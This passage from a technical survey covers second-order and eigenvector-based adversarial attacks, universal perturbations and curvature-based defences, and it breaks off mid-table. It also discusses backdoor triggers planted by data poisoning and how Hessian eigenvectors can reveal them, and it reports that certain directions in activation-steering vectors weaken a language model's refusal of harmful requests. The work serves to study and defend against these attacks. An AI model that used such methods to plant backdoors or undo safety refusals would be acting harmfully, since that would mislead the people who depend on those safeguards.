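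They got their most dramatic result with iterated gradient steps and a cap on each value, not with an eigenvector. On a network that colours grey photographs, this attack lowered the output quality by more than 10 decibels. They avoided the quadratic method for large images because the Jacobian of an autoencoder for 680 × 480 colour images would have around 8 × 10¹¹ entries. Power iteration removes this memory obstacle because it needs only products with J and Jᵀ, but they did not test the L2 eigenvector attack on colourisation.

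They also left an iterated version of the eigenvector attack for later, because the output error is no longer zero after the first step and the gradient term can no longer be dropped. The trust-region problem covers this case because it keeps that term. If the attacker takes f(x) as the reference output, the gradient at a perturbed input x̃ is 2Jᵀ(f(x̃) − f(x)), where J is the Jacobian at x̃. The attacker knows every quantity in this formula and can include the gradient term from the second step on.

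### Following the curvature of the Fisher metric

The Fisher matrix changes from point to point, so the most sensitive direction at x may no longer be the most sensitive one halfway to the edge of the ball. To account for this, the "two-step spectral attack" by Tron and colleagues takes a first step v along the leading eigenvector at x, recomputes the Fisher matrix at x + v, and takes a second step w along the new leading eigenvector. The Fisher matrix also defines distances between inputs, and the two steps approximate a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line when the measure of distance varies from place to place.

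The first test of the attack used a network with eight hidden units that had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two-step attack used 60% of the budget in its first step. On 5,000 random points, it raised the fooling rate by at most half a percentage point across the whole square of inputs and by almost one point near the centre, where the curvature is greatest.

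This gain provides little evidence about Fisher geometry. The XOR network has two classes, so its Fisher eigenvector lies along the gradient. The experiment therefore compares one gradient step with two, and a second gradient step usually helps.

On MNIST, Tron and colleagues attacked a four-layer ReLU network with budgets from 0 to 10, and their method outperformed the one-step attack of Zhao and colleagues at all of them. The advantage was small at low budgets, largest at intermediate ones and smaller again at high ones, where the approximation no longer holds. A budget of 10 is enough to erase most digits completely, because the vector of pixel values of an MNIST digit has a typical length of about 9. Tron and colleagues compared their method only with the one-step attack, though a two-step gradient attack would be the natural control.

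Tron and colleagues formulate the second step of the attack as maximising wᵀFw, with F evaluated at x + v, subject to ‖v + w‖ ≤ ε. If F does not change between the two points, the exact solution reverses the first step. With v = 0.6εv₁, the largest allowed w is −1.6εv₁, and the attack ends at −εv₁. Their simplified version avoids this by limiting the second step to the unused 0.4ε. Their shortcut for the XOR network instead sets ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² = ε², which can exceed the budget. If ‖v‖ = 0.6ε, then ‖w‖ = 0.8ε, and two steps in the same direction add up to 1.4ε. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring ‖v + w‖ directly.

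### The trust-region attack

The trust-region attack of Yao and colleagues takes many steps, each of which solves a quadratic problem inside a small ball. The attacker tries to lower s, the correct logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong class. The chosen class is usually the one with the smallest ratio s/‖∇s‖, which to first order has the nearest boundary. After each step, the attacker clips the image, compares the actual change in s with the predicted one, and adjusts the ball's radius.

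In 2018 they compared it with two established attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. DeepFool moves repeatedly towards a linear approximation of the nearest boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that balances the size of the perturbation against misclassification. The table gives perturbation lengths for ResNet-50 on ImageNet as percentages of the image's length.

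| Attack | Mean length | Longest needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.17% | 3.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Trust region, fixed radius | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| Trust region, adjusted radius | 0.14% | 2.3% |

The trust-region attack took about 1 second per image, compared with 27 seconds for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Checking the actual change against the predicted change did not improve the perturbations here, since the version with a fixed radius did slightly better. But the check removes the need to tune the radius by hand, which Yao and colleagues did for the fixed version.

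These results use no second-order information, because the logits of a ReLU network have zero Hessian almost everywhere, so each step is an ordinary gradient step. To test the effect of the Hessian, Yao and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish, a smooth activation function, and ran the attack with and without the second-order term. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent for a fully connected network and a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Without an attack, their accuracies were 62.4% and 76.6%, respectively.

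| Steps | Fully connected, gradient | Fully connected, with Hessian | AlexNet, gradient | AlexNet, with Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.63 | 47.84 | 51.51 | 50.96 |
| 2 | 33.70 | 33.37 | 28.17 | 26.97 |
| 3 | 22.24 | 21.49 | 12.45 | 10.73 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 7.39 | 2.61 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On the fully connected network, the second-order version is slightly worse after the first step, although Yao and colleagues state that it is better at every step. Its largest advantage anywhere is 1.7 percentage points. On AlexNet, adding the Hessian to a two-step attack lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas adding a third gradient step lowers it by 15.7. The third step also takes less computation, because solving the quadratic problem requires several Hessian-vector products. The comparison fixes the radius of each step but not the total length, so it isn't strictly at equal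 ε.

### Newton's direction is weaker than the gradient

"Second-order attack" can also mean a step along the Newton direction H⁻¹g, which Yao and colleagues tested in their 2018 study of Hessians. It was weaker than the gradient attack. On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 2.8, the Newton attack left the network with 33.2% accuracy and the gradient attack left 14.3%. With a cap of 0.1 on each value, the signs of H⁻¹g left 82.0% and the signs of g left 60.4%. The Newton direction was also weaker in the CIFAR-10 results in the section on matrices. These results are not evidence against attacking along v₁, because H⁻¹g suppresses that direction.

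In the same experiments on MNIST, the ten-step fast gradient sign method was a weaker baseline than the single-step version, leaving 77.3% accuracy rather than 60.4%. Someone who ran only the ten-step version would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by 17 points. An iterated attack cannot do worse than the single step if it includes the single-step result and keeps the best image it finds.

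Yao and colleagues also tested networks retrained on adversarial images, but they used test images perturbed to fool the original network. On CIFAR-10, the network retrained with the L2 gradient attack reached 57.4% accuracy on these images. This measures resistance to transferred attacks, and attacking the retrained network directly could lower its accuracy further.

### What evaluators use now

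Robustness tests in 2026 rely mainly on AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, introduced in 2020, that needs no tuning. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, lists the components. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. *S2O* also reports results for the fast gradient sign method, 20-step PGD and a 20-step attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss.

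The variety guards against gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless although adversarial examples still exist nearby. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many defences appeared robust for this reason until stronger attacks broke them. The eigenvector attack has the same weakness as the gradient attack. Multiplying the small classifier's scores by 100 makes p₂ about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds to zero. Both g and F are then exactly zero, although the boundary is still 0.4 away. An attack that uses only the predicted class or the logits can still find the boundary.

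Recent work on curvature mostly uses these standard attacks for evaluation. Wei and colleagues use the Fisher eigenvector to create training images but evaluate the trained networks with AutoAttack under an L2 budget of 0.5 and with ten iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack. *SORA* uses second-order information in training and reports accuracy under ten-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues present λ_max as a diagnostic that complements attack-based tests.

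Curvature is also a poor predictor of how easily an attack succeeds. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates the curvature of decision boundaries while attacking a network using only its outputs. Boundaries were less curved in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, than in targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one, yet most attacks converged faster in the untargeted setting.

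Zhao, Tron and their colleagues compare the eigenvector with single-step attacks and simple iterated versions of them, but they do not test whether it finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack or a well-tuned PGD attack would miss at the same ε. It probably finds few. Roth and colleagues showed that PGD with large steps on the output change is itself a form of power iteration, so PGD tends to find the same direction without a separate eigenvalue calculation.

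The eigenvector is most likely to help as a starting point for PGD. When the gradient is zero or nearly perpendicular to v₁, PGD from the original input may never move along the direction in which the loss curves most. Starting two extra runs at x + εv₁ and x − εv₁ removes that risk, and keeping the best result for each image ensures that they cannot weaken the attack. Counting the images on which these runs succeed and AutoAttack fails would measure what the eigenvector adds.

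## Finding one perturbation for many inputs

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker computes once and adds to every input. It succeeds if it stays within the budget and changes the predicted class for most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that small universal perturbations can fool image classifiers. Its algorithm works through a set of images and adjusts δ repeatedly.

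### From one Jacobian to a sum

For inputs x₁, …, x_N, linearising the network at each input gives the output changes J(xᵢ)δ. Their squared lengths add up to another quadratic form:

Σ‖J(xᵢ)δ‖² = δᵀSδ, with S = ΣJ(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ).

S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the single-input solution still applies. The maximum is ε²λ_max, reached at δ = ±εv₁, where v₁ is the leading eigenvector of S. Stacking the Jacobians into a tall matrix A gives AᵀA = S, so v₁ is also the right singular vector of A with the largest singular value. Each step of power iteration takes N times as much computation as for a single input.

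Suppose a network has one output and two input values, and its Jacobian is (2, 0) at input A and (1.2, 1.6) at input B. Then S has rows (5.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56), and its eigenvalues are 6.4 and 1.6.

| Direction of δ | Squared change at A | Squared change at B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A: (1, 0) | 4ε² | 1.44ε² | 5.44ε² |
| Best for B: (0.6, 0.8) | 1.44ε² | 4ε² | 5.44ε² |
| Leading eigenvector of S: (0.894, 0.447) | 3.2ε² | 3.2ε² | 6.4ε² |

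The shared optimum lies halfway between the two individual ones and achieves 80% of the possible effect on each input. In general, λ_max of the sum cannot exceed the sum of the individual largest eigenvalues, and it reaches that limit only if all the inputs share a leading eigenvector. If 100 inputs had mutually perpendicular one-row Jacobians of equal norm, the best shared perturbation would achieve 1% of the limit. A strong universal perturbation therefore requires many inputs to be sensitive in similar directions.

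The sum also gives more weight to the most sensitive inputs. If the Jacobian at A were (20, 0), the shared optimum would lie within 0.3° of A's best direction, and the squared change at B would be only about 36% of its maximum. Dividing each term by its largest eigenvalue would give the inputs equal weight.

### Gradients can cancel, but squares cannot

An attacker who knows the labels can average the quadratic models of the loss instead. The average is also quadratic, with the mean gradient and the mean Hessian, so the best shared δ solves a trust-region problem. But gradients at different inputs may point in opposite directions and cancel. If they have equal lengths and independent random directions, their mean over N inputs is shorter by a factor of about √N. Terms such as JᵀJ and the Fisher matrix have no negative eigenvalues, so they cannot cancel when averaged. The eigenvector therefore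 matters more for universal attacks than for single inputs.

A universal attack can also use the gradients qᵢ without averaging them, by taking the leading eigenvector of Σqᵢqᵢᵀ. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, derive this method from a lower bound on the loss. They first smooth the loss by averaging it over Gaussian noise, which limits how fast its gradient can change to some rate β. Along a unit direction u, a step of size α then raises the loss at input i by at least

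αuᵀqᵢ − ½βα².

Choosing the best α for each input gives (uᵀqᵢ)²/(2β), and the sum of these terms is largest when u is the leading eigenvector.

The derivation lets α vary in size and sign between inputs, but a universal perturbation has one length and one sign for all of them. If the two Jacobians in the example above are loss gradients and the one at B has its sign flipped, S and v₁ stay the same, but to first order a step along v₁ now raises one loss by 1.79ε and lowers the other by the same amount. The method finds a direction in which many inputs are sensitive, but only a test on the real loss can show whether one sign raises the loss for most of them.

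The eigenvector worked well in the experiments of Lei and colleagues, which use a true L2 budget. They attacked two transformer networks, ECCT and CrossMPT, that reconstruct transmitted messages from noisy signals. With one of the codes, at the highest signal quality tested, ECCT got about one message in 2,200 wrong without an attack and one in 1,700 with random noise of the same length as the attacks. An iterated universal attack raised the error rate to one in 360, and the eigenvector raised it to one in 150. The eigenvector also beat the iterated attack in all 16 combinations of network and code at the two lower signal qualities.

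The size of the budget in these experiments is unclear. The formula limits the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.001 of the signal's, but the text describes a limit of 0.001 of the signal's energy, which would allow a perturbation about 32 times as large. Random noise had a noticeable effect, which suggests the larger value.

Lei and colleagues also bound how many samples the eigenvector needs. If no gradient is longer than L and the two largest eigenvalues of the true average matrix differ by Δ, then with probability at least 1 − η the angle between the estimated and true eigenvectors satisfies

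sin(angle) ≤ (4√2 L²/Δ)√(ln(4n/η)/N).

Since Δ cannot exceed L², guaranteeing an angle below 30° with 95% probability takes at least 1,100 samples when n = 64 and 2,100 when n = 150,528. The input dimension n has little effect, but a gap Δ of L²/10 would require 100 times as many samples. Practical attacks on images have needed far fewer samples than this worst-case guarantee requires.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

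In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) applied the stacked-Jacobian method to a hidden layer instead of the output. They reasoned that a large change early in the network would probably propagate and alter the prediction. The method needs no labels.

They also generalised the norms. A (p, q)-singular vector of A maximises ‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1, where ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |vᵢ|ᵖ. To find it, they repeat a modified power iteration:

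1. Compute Av and replace each entry a with sign(a)|a|^(q−1).
2. Multiply the result by Aᵀ.
3. Replace each entry b with sign(b)|b|^(p′−1), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, and rescale.

With p = q = 2, steps 1 and 3 only change the vector's length, so the method is ordinary power iteration on AᵀA. Khrulkov and Oseledets used p = ∞, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. Step 3 then keeps only the signs, so every value changes by the full cap. This problem has no efficient exact solution in general (see the section on matrices), so the iteration may stop at a local maximum.

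Their cap on the change to each pixel value was 10 on the 0–255 scale. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, this allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 15.2, about 30 times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The results therefore concern an attack that is related to the L2 eigenvector attack and has a large budget.

They used 64 ImageNet images and q = 10 to compute one perturbation for each of several layers in three networks of the time, then measured the fooling rate on 50,000 images.

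| Network and layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, block 2 pooling | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16, block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% |
| VGG-16, block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19, block 2 pooling | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19, block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19, block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50, first convolution | 60 | 44% |
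| ResNet50, a late layer in block 5 | 139 | 34% |

In each network, the layer with the largest singular value in the table was not the best one to attack. Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge this but suggest that singular values correspond roughly to fooling rates when whole networks are compared. Both VGG networks do have much larger singular values and higher top fooling rates than ResNet50. Between the two VGG networks, however, VGG-19 has the higher top fooling rate despite having the smaller singular value at every layer listed.

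Such comparisons are unreliable anyway, because hidden-layer singular values depend on scale, as λ_max does. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the first layer's singular values ten times as large without changing any prediction.

The number of images had surprisingly little effect on the fooling rate. For the pooling layer of VGG-19, 16 images gave a rate of 56%, and with q = 5 the rate levelled off at about 63%. Generating a perturbation from 32 images in 30 iterations took about a minute and gave a rate of roughly 60%. The 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached only about 20%, and it needed around 3,000 images to match the singular-vector method.

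The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, while those networks' own perturbations fooled them on 52% and 44%. Maximising the change in a hidden layer therefore does not necessarily maximise the fooling rate.

### Changing only 5% of the pixels

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, added a limit on how many entries of δ may be nonzero. After each multiplication by Aᵀ, their algorithm keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. It starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, because the iteration is guaranteed to converge only from a good starting point.

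They computed each perturbation from 256 ImageNet images, chose the layer and other settings on 5,000 more, and tested on the rest of the 50,000-image validation set. The sparse perturbations changed 5% of the pixels. The last column gives the results of the earlier dense method with its own tuned settings.

| Network | Fooling rate, sparse | Fooling rate, dense |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
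| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet101 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT base | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The sparse attack's rate exceeded 50% on six of the nine networks. Among images that the networks had classified correctly before the attack, the rate exceeded 50% on five, because ViT's rate dropped to 46.8%.

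The two columns show attacks with different budgets. The dense attack could change each value by at most 10/255, while the sparse one could change a value by up to 1, the full range from black to white. Changing 2,509 values by 1 gives a Euclidean length of 50 before clipping, compared with 15.2 for the dense attack.

Another experiment by Kuvshinova and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. On ResNet152, the sparse attack matched the dense attack's fooling rate by changing only 0.27% of the pixels, or about 135. If each of these pixels changes by 1 in one colour channel, the perturbation's L2 length is 11.6, and if each changes by 1 in all three, it is 20.2. The dense perturbation's length, 15.2, lies between these values, so much of the sparse attack's apparent advantage under an L2 budget may come from its longer perturbations.

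A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is an obvious way to remove isolated bright or dark pixels. A 3 × 3 filter cut the fooling rate on EfficientNetB0 from 37% to 17%, but DenseNet161 still changed its prediction for 95% of the images.

Researchers still choose q by trial and error. Values near 5 worked best in the 2017 experiments, while q = 1 worked best for all nine networks in the sparse attack. Neither study reports fooling rates for the ordinary singular vector (p = q = 2) under an L2 budget.

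Universal attacks still worked in a 2025 benchmark. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested ResNet50 networks trained with and without labels. Averaged over several universal attacks, the network trained with labels lost 50% of its ImageNet accuracy. MoCoV3, the most robust of those trained without labels, lost 38%, compared with 54% under attacks tailored to each image. Newer universal attacks tend to use iterated optimisation. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, vary the model's parameters and the data while searching for δ.

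### Why inputs share sensitive directions

A universal perturbation must push many different inputs across the decision boundary near them. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for how one perturbation can do this, one based on the direction of the boundary and one on its curvature.

If the boundary near each input is flat, a perturbation has to follow the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Suppose the normals at all inputs lie in a subspace of m dimensions and every input is at distance 1 from the boundary. Their theorem then guarantees a δ of length √(em)/a, where e ≈ 2.718, such that δ or −δ changes the class for all but a fraction a of the inputs. The choice of sign is essential because, with a linear two-class model and equally common classes, a single δ pushes one class towards the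 boundary and the other away from it, so it can fool the model on at most half the inputs.

A boundary that curves towards the input removes this restriction, since steps of either sign along a curved direction can cross it. If the boundary has curvature of at least κ in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, a single δ of length

√(2 ln(2/a)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

is enough. In these units, κ can be at most 1. With m = 50, a = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the length is 3.4, whereas the flat theorem gives 117 for the same m and a.

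Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the Hessian of the difference between the two competing scores, restricted to directions along the boundary. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the leading eigenvectors. They then scaled random combinations of these vectors to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools most images. These perturbations fooled nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Combinations of the boundary normals did worse.

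These results also explain why universal perturbations are diverse. Any two of the random combinations shown have a cosine similarity below 0.1, so retraining a network on some of them leaves many others effective. The curved directions were partly the same in a second network, which helps explain why these perturbations transfer between networks.

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the ease of an attack depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape, so curvature alone does not make an input vulnerable. It also notes that ReLU networks resemble smooth functions on scales larger than their linear pieces. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere, so a useful estimate of curvature needs finite differences with steps long enough to cross several pieces. The 85% result comes from one small network, and larger networks would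 need the same test, with eigenvectors and iterated attacks compared at equal length.

### A planted perturbation in the averaged Hessian

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a universal perturbation instead of searching for one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a fraction of the training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained network then tends to assign any image with the trigger to that class. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) investigated whether the trigger appears in the leading eigenvectors of the input Hessian averaged over a dataset.

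The theory models a wide network as kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. Suppose the poisoned examples form a tight cluster at distance r from a test image with the trigger, and similarity decays over a length scale s. If the poison shifts the prediction by Δf, it adds an eigenvalue of about

(r²/s⁴)(Δf)²

to the Hessian at that image. With s = 1 and Δf = 1, this is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.01 at r = 0.1. A poison that almost duplicates the test image in the model's internal features can therefore be fully effective and leave hardly any curvature to detect.

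The experiments used a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an L-shaped trigger and ten Lanczos iterations. As the poisoned fraction grew, the attack began to succeed before the leading eigenvector resembled the trigger. In one CIFAR-10 series with 1% of the data poisoned, the largest overlap between the trigger and any computed eigenvector was 0.50, where 1 means identical directions. With 2% poisoned, the largest overlap was 0.38, and it came from the second eigenvector. Penalizing the input gradient during training raised the overlap to 0.94 at 1% and 0.95 at 2%. All of these overlaps are far above chance, since a random direction would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014 with the trigger, but a defender who inspects only v₁ could miss them.

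Randomly cropping and flipping the training images made detection harder, because the trigger could then appear at a different position in the eigenvector. A subtler poison that slightly warps the whole image was easier to detect, and produced a visible grid pattern in the eigenvector when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

Granziol overstates the results in describing networks trained with the gradient penalty and data augmentation as immune to poisoning. With 2% of the data poisoned and the strongest penalty in the comparison, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 passes through the data and 70.7% after 450.

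The overlap calculation uses the known trigger, which a real defender does not have. The study does not show how often someone looking at eigenvectors would recognise an unknown trigger, or mistake a harmless pattern for one. It also does not test the eigenvector as an attack. Adding ±εv₁ to clean images and counting how many the model then assigns to the target class would show whether the eigenvector recovers a working trigger.

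### One vector added to a language model's activations

The same mathematics applies when the shared perturbation is added to a network's internal activations instead of its input. Activation steering adds a vector to a language model's activations at one layer to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse harmful requests more often. The standard method computes this vector as the average difference in activations between examples with and without the desired behaviour. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it acts as a universal perturbation of the activations.

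In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) study how sensitive the behaviour is to changes in the steering vector. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a first word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They average the Hessian of this loss with respect to the steering vector over 12 prompts and compute eigenvectors with 40 Lanczos iterations, which takes about 40 seconds per layer.

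They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three open models released in 2024, on four behaviours at three layers each. Across these 36 conditions, the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue found ranged from 50 to 3,727. This ratio depends partly on how many iterations the computation runs. In one condition, it rose from 766 to 1,488 when they increased the iterations from 20 to 80.

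They then projected the steering vector onto the 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, scaled this "sharp" part up to the original length, and steered with it alone. The model favoured the undesired word over the desired one on 53% to 100% of inputs, which they interpret as a reversal of the intended behaviour in every condition. However, random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 results for the sharp part are no higher than 86%. The measure also counts prompts on which the model would have favoured the undesired word without steering. The evidence that the sharp part has a different effect from random directions is strongest for refusal in Qwen and Llama, where the rates were 97% to 100%.

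The results for generated text are more convincing. The sharp part makes up only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length, but removing it improved the behaviour scores in all 25 conditions. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The standard steering vector was meant to increase refusals but lowered the rate to 36–44%. With its sharp part removed, the vector raised the rate to 88–98%. In one of these conditions, removing a single eigenvector raised refusals from 44% to 90%. But removing too many eigenvectors can lower the score. On a Llama test of honest disagreement, removing 25 gave a worse score than removing none.

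These experiments show that a few high-curvature directions can matter a great deal, but they don't show that these are the worst directions for a given length. The gradient of the averaged loss is generally not zero at the steering vector, so the worst change of length ε solves a trust-region problem. Azizi and colleagues do not compare the eigenvectors with a gradient step of equal length. Removing 15 random directions before generating text would be another useful control. Azizi and colleagues also sort eigenvalues by absolute value, so their sharp directions can include some along which the loss curves downwards. The experiments leave open whether eigenvectors from 12 prompts remain valid for a different kind of prompt, and whether the results extend to larger models.

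## Training and detection based on the leading eigenvalue

A defender can use λ_max too, either by keeping it small during training or by computing it for each new input and flagging unusual values.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each image, the program estimates the leading eigenvector v₁ of the Fisher matrix with one power iteration. It scales v₁ to length ε, adds it to the image, and measures the KL divergence D between the predictions before and after. The network then minimises

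(mean cross-entropy on labelled images) + α × (mean of D(εv₁) over all images).

The second term needs no labels, so it can include unlabelled images. In the quadratic model, D(εv₁) = ½ε²λ_max, which makes the penalty ½αε² times the average λ_max. Only the product αε² matters when ε is small, so Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε.

The eigenvector depends on the network's weights, but the program treats it as a constant when it differentiates the penalty. For an exact eigenvector, this causes no error in the quadratic model, because v₁ maximises the quadratic form and turning it slightly does not change the form's value to first order. The whole method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

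The table gives the 2017 test errors in percent. Random noise uses a random direction instead of the eigenvector. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and number of labels | No penalty | Random noise | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
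| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

These errors are on unaltered images, so they measure generalisation rather than resistance to attack. The eigenvector method helps most when labels are scarce. With all the MNIST labels, training on the L2 gradient attack gave an error of 0.71%, only seven more mistakes per 10,000 images than the eigenvector method.

Miyato and colleagues also ran a small robustness test on CIFAR-10. They computed virtual adversarial perturbations on one network trained with the penalty and on another trained without it, then tested both networks on both sets of perturbed images. At perturbation lengths around 1, the network trained with the penalty made far fewer mistakes. But the test used the same kind of perturbation as the training, so it provides little evidence about resistance to PGD or AutoAttack.

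The best ε for CIFAR-10 was also very large. Miyato and colleagues describe the resulting images as "on the verge of total corruption". The quadratic model is unlikely to be accurate at that distance, so interpreting the penalty as an average of λ_max only roughly describes what the training did.

### The largest eigenvalue or the sum

For random noise of length ε, the quadratic model gives an average KL divergence of

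½ε² × (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/n.

Noise training therefore penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas virtual adversarial training penalises the largest. Miyato and colleagues give this as one reason why virtual adversarial training performs better.

With few classes, however, the sum is not much larger than the maximum. A ten-class network has at most nine nonzero Fisher eigenvalues, so their sum lies between λ_max and 9λ_max. Dividing by n has a larger effect. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so noise of the same length needs an α between 87 and 784 to produce an equally strong penalty. The noise penalty also varies widely, and if one eigenvalue dominates, the penalty from a single random direction has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean.

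Miyato and colleagues tested whether this randomness explains the difference. On MNIST, the relative spread of the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large for noise as for virtual adversarial perturbations. They averaged nine random perturbations per update to remove this disadvantage and used the best α they found for noise training, 7. Noise training still did worse, and they conclude that the choice of direction matters in itself. However, the two penalties were not equally strong. In the quadratic model, the noise penalty at α = 7 is at most 8% as strong as the virtual adversarial penalty. Since 7 was the best value they found, strengthening the noise penalty evidently was not enough to match virtual adversarial training.

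### A penalty that lost the Jacobian

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted to add λ_max of the Fisher matrix F to the training loss. They considered F too large to handle and λ_max too hard to write as a formula, so they made two substitutions.

The first starts from F = JᵀGJ, where J is the Jacobian of the probabilities and G is the K × K matrix diag(1/p). They replaced F with G. They then replaced the largest eigenvalue of G with the sum of its eigenvalues, which gives the penalty

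1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_K.

The second substitution is harmless, because the sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The first removes J, the only part of F that describes how the input affects the output. The remaining penalty depends only on the predicted probabilities and is smallest when they are all equal. It therefore discourages confident predictions, much like label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly mixed labels. Shen and colleagues discuss this similarity.

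The penalty and λ_max can move in opposite directions. In the two-class example from the section on matrices, multiplying the logits by ten lowers λ_max from 0.36 to about 10⁻⁷ but raises the penalty from 11 to 3.6 billion.

Shen and colleagues report lower fooling rates and unchanged clean accuracy for several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. These results may show that discouraging overconfidence helps against the attacks tested, but they are not evidence about λ_max. The work also predates AutoAttack.

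A penalty that keeps the Jacobian is practical when there are few classes, because computing the sum of the eigenvalues of F, Σₖ pₖ‖∇ln pₖ‖², takes one backward pass per class. The K × K shortcut gives λ_max from the same gradients.

### Penalising the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began by taking a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning it on adversarial examples to make it resist attack. The eigenvalues of its loss Hessian shrank sharply. The table gives its accuracy in percent when an attack may change each input value by up to 4/255.

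| Network | One gradient-sign step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

Before fine-tuning, attacks with more steps did much more damage. After fine-tuning, one step did almost as much damage as 20. The theory predicts this for a loss with little curvature, because the gradient then stays close to its value at the original image throughout the permitted region.

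Lower curvature could still be a side effect of the fine-tuning and not the reason for the robustness. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. Their penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries. They estimate Hz from the gradients at x and x + hz:

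‖Hz‖² ≈ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²/h².

The step h is deliberately not tiny, because the exact Hessian of a ReLU network contains no information about nearby kinks. The method uses directions known to have high curvature instead of random vectors, because only a few eigenvalues are large.

Squaring makes the penalty large for negative eigenvalues too. For H = diag(4, −5), the penalty is 16 + 25 = 41, although the curvature in the direction with eigenvalue −5 lowers the loss, which hinders the attacker. So the penalty favours a nearly linear loss, not just a small λ_max.

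The next table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack is 20-step PGD, which changes each input value by at most 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
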